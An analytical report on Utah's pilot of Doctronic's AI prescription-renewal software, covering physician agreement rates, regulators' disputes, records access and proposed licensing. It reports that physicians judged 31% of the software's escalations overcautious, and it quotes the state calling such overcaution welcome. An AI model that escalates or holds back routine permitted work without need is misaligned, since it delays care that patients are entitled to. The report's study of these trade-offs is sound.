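In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician thought renewal was appropriate. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

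The next table converts these percentages into cases per 1,000.

| Software's decision | Physicians' view | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | The first wanted more information, the second would have renewed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither would have renewed without more information | 22 |
| Escalate | The physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | The physician found this overcautious | 87 |

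Without a check, the software would have sent out between 22 and 65 renewals per 1,000 cases that a physician would have held back, depending on whether one or two objections are needed to hold a renewal. Most of these patients would probably have come to no harm. A physician who asks for more information hasn't found a mistake, and the state reports that Doctronic itself rated the early disagreements no higher than "minor-to-moderate" on a published risk scale.

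The 91% figure is more useful than the 97% figure, which is biased in the software's favor. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only 83% of the recommendations.

Physicians also disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree among themselves. If so, some of the 9% is ordinary variation in judgement, and physicians themselves might not meet a pass mark of 98%. But the software and the physicians could agree that often while making the same mistakes.

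The agreement rate is also likely to be too high because the first reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and had already seen the software's decision. They may have accepted some decisions too readily, as doctors did with the flawed draft messages. They also saw only the information the software had collected, so they couldn't know what a patient would have said to a question it never asked.

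The sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare, and reports of the results give percentages without the number of cases. Doctronic gave the state usage figures, which the radio station KUER published in October. Nonalgorithmic summarises them as 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. The 72% figure probably leaves out people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. The results up to May therefore cover a few hundred recommendations at most. With 300 recommendations, the Wilson interval around 91% would run from 87% to 94%.

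Even so, the reviews were worth doing. Before the launch, the best available figure was 99.2% agreement on treatment in urgent care, and a few months later Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that the Department of Commerce had cited a match of more than 99%. When physicians first reviewed the recommended renewals, they held back about 9%. The two measures aren't the same, but anyone who planned the service around the earlier figure would have expected far fewer objections.

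Doctronic has also said that there were no adverse events, but this is weak evidence of safety. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but it doesn't provide for follow-up calls like those in the Penda trial, and patients who feel unwell after a renewal may call their own doctor instead. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefit either, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It also said that outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit on purpose, though it thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

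Doctronic is already considering approving more requests. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" in response to the overcautious escalations. The state seems less eager. It calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in lines that appear to come from its data sheet and are reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). The software has so far failed to distinguish the 87 overcautious cases per 1,000 from the 193 that needed a physician. Unless that changes, approving the first group would mean also approving some of the second. The 91% figure was measured at the current threshold, so it would no longer describe the system in use once Doctronic changes that threshold.

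An independent evaluation is under way, but no results seem to have appeared. There also seems to have been no announcement that the pilot has entered Phase Two.

### The demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They said they had heard about the agreement only after the system was live. They also said that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new interactions, and decide whether the drug still works. Without this reassessment, they warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

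The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. That was a good reason not to suspend Phase One, but it didn't address the board's objection to renewals without a physician or justify moving to Phase Two.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates don't establish safety by themselves. It wanted independently validated evidence before the software gained more autonomy. Both groups represent people whose work the software might replace, but that doesn't invalidate their point about agreement rates, because two physicians and the software could all renew a drug when a blood test would have shown that it should be stopped.

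Part of the dispute was about who oversaw the pilot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the five overseers were all AI specialists and none were doctors. The state has since set up a working group with the medical board and an advisory group that includes several clinicians. The federal government is unlikely to settle the dispute, since the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

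The office also found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot and deleting the malpractice clause, which would have let the company take over a physician's decision without accepting responsibility for it.

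### Are ordinary renewals based on better information?

Critics' main practical objection was that Doctronic's software doesn't have access to the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not reliably the patient's kidney function, blood pressure, new diagnoses, or a specialist's recent instruction to stop taking the drug.

In its memorandum of 6 May, the state answered that requiring a full medical record would hold the software to a standard that several accepted services don't meet. It pointed out that ordinary renewals are often based on limited records too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never treated. In Utah, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records, without a prescriber's approval.

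This is the right kind of argument, because patients can only choose among the options they have, and those usually don't include perfect care. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. If one of them would otherwise go without blood pressure tablets, a renewal based on a short questionnaire is probably much better than nothing.

But the argument holds only if the two situations are similar, and the memorandum acknowledges that they often aren't. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. The pilot treats chronic disease, where a patient's history matters most. The office concludes that the comparison is "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model". An emergency refill is also a stopgap for someone who can't reach her doctor, whereas a patient could use Doctronic for several renewals in a row before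 having to see a clinician.

The state then argues that mandatory access to records would add little because its drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which gives metformin, a drug on the list, as an example of one for which kidney tests are relevant. A few pages later, the state calls for current laboratory results before the release of certain blood thinners, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a common blood pressure drug. These precautions are sensible, but they would be unnecessary if the list had already removed the need for records.

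The memorandum also compares the services by how much information each has, not by how often each makes mistakes. It acknowledges that there is little national data on how closely clinicians review renewals. If clinicians review them poorly, the software could be safer than current practice even without the records, and the state would have a much stronger case than the one it made. The agreement describes no comparison group, so the pilot isn't set up to test whether the software is safer.

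The claimed benefits have the same weakness. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes the cost of the medicine, which a $4 renewal doesn't reduce. The number of lives the pilot could save depends on how many of its users would otherwise have missed doses. A user who could have messaged her own doctor gains some convenience but loses a better-informed check, because her doctor has her blood results. The state could learn a lot by asking every user what she would have done without the service.

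The office eventually compromised by requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and to record the reason if they decline. Patients who decline can still get the renewal. This is reasonable for patients with no doctor, but harder to defend for those who have a doctor and a record and decline because sharing is a nuisance. The software could treat the two groups differently.

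### From renewals to first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. They cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). Vaidya (2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*) reports that all three could eventually run without human review. The programme now includes Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic and Legion (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

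Letting software write a first prescription is a bigger step than letting it renew one. When software renews a drug, a clinician has already made the diagnosis, chosen the treatment and seen the patient tolerate it. For a first prescription, the software has to make the diagnosis and choose a treatment the patient will tolerate. Results from the renewal pilot therefore can't settle whether software should write first prescriptions, just as urgent-care results couldn't settle the question of renewals. Acne is a sensible place to start because it is visible and rarely urgent, but the risk depends on which drugs the pilot covers. A mild cream can do little damage, while isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects.

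Utah has since improved its process by including outside evaluators in the new pilots from the start (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, have signed contracts to test tools and report back. Still, Utah expanded the programme before anyone had published an independent evaluation of the first pilot, and its slides mention about 40 further proposals.

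### How else could a model gain or lose independence?

Utah's agreements are temporary, and the state is now considering permanent rules. The arrangements below differ mainly in who decides whether a model is ready and what evidence they consider.

| Arrangement | What allows more independence | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's agreement | "Consistent safety", with no figure | Notice from either side, an unresolved breach, or the end of the term |
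| Legion Health's agreement | Over 98% agreement on 250 requests, then over 99% on 1,000 | The end of the 12-month term |
| Utah's draft law | A temporary agreement with the state | The end of that agreement |
| A licence for AI (an idea in Utah's slides) | An FDA evaluation, then a "digital residency" that the state monitors | Enforcement by the licensing division |
| Garfield AI, an English law firm | The regulator's authorisation, then the firm's own checks | Action by the regulator |

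Utah published the draft law on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft divides clinical AI into systems that only assist, systems that act first under a written protocol, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without "meaningful review". For a review to count as meaningful, a licensed clinician must judge each output with that one patient in mind before the patient receives it, and must be free to change or reject it.

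The draft also lists what doesn't count as meaningful review: checking only a sample, checking afterwards, confirming that a form is complete, or letting the output proceed unless a clinician objects. A review also fails if the clinician is too rushed or overloaded to judge each output properly, or lacks the information to do so. This standard is close to the line between assisted and unassisted use, and it rules out a doctor signing a batch of prescriptions unread. By this standard, Phases Two and Three of Doctronic's pilot involve no meaningful review. They could go ahead only under a temporary agreement with the state, which could not waive liability for malpractice.

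The last condition will be hard to enforce unless hospitals must keep records of review times and planted errors, because few would call their own reviews inadequate.

Another of the state's ideas is to license software much as it licenses physicians, who pass an examination and then work under supervision for years. A medical licence assumes that the doctor who qualified is the same person who treats patients later, but a company can replace its model overnight. A software licence would therefore have to name the version, the task and the patients it covers, and a major update would have to send the software back to supervised practice. Suspending one bad doctor protects her patients without affecting anyone else's care, but suspending a widely used system would stop its errors everywhere and leave all its patients without the service on the same day. A regulator might hesitate to do that,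 so it should require a plan for the patients before granting the licence.

The same problem affects provisional approval, which the UK's National Commission backed in its September report. Provisional approval lets a product into use before the evidence is complete, so it needs an end date and a list of results that the company must produce by then. Otherwise it tends to become permanent as patients come to rely on the product. Doctronic's agreement does have an end date, 12 months from October 2025, and allows one extension of up to 12 more months. Since the pilot was still running on 1 December 2026, the state has presumably extended it. The pilot completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, and at that rate the less common groups of medicines may not reach 250 renewals each before October 2027.

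In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, an English law firm built around a language model, to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The software drafts demand letters and court documents, and takes each step only after the client has approved it. It can't propose case law, which removes the risk of invented precedents. Named solicitors remain accountable for the work. At the start, co-founder Philip Young checked every document himself and planned to check only a sample later.

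The client's approval isn't a professional check, because most clients hire the firm so that they don't have to know the procedure. Once Young checks only a sample, most of the work becomes unassisted use. This is easier to accept than an unchecked prescription, because a mistake usually costs a client money, the sum is capped, and the other side and a judge can both object before anyone has to pay. Many small businesses would otherwise write off such debts, because a solicitor would cost more than they could recover. The person with the most to lose may be the recipient of a mistaken claim, who never chose the service and may pay out of fear. Neither the firm nor its regulator seems to have published how often that happens.
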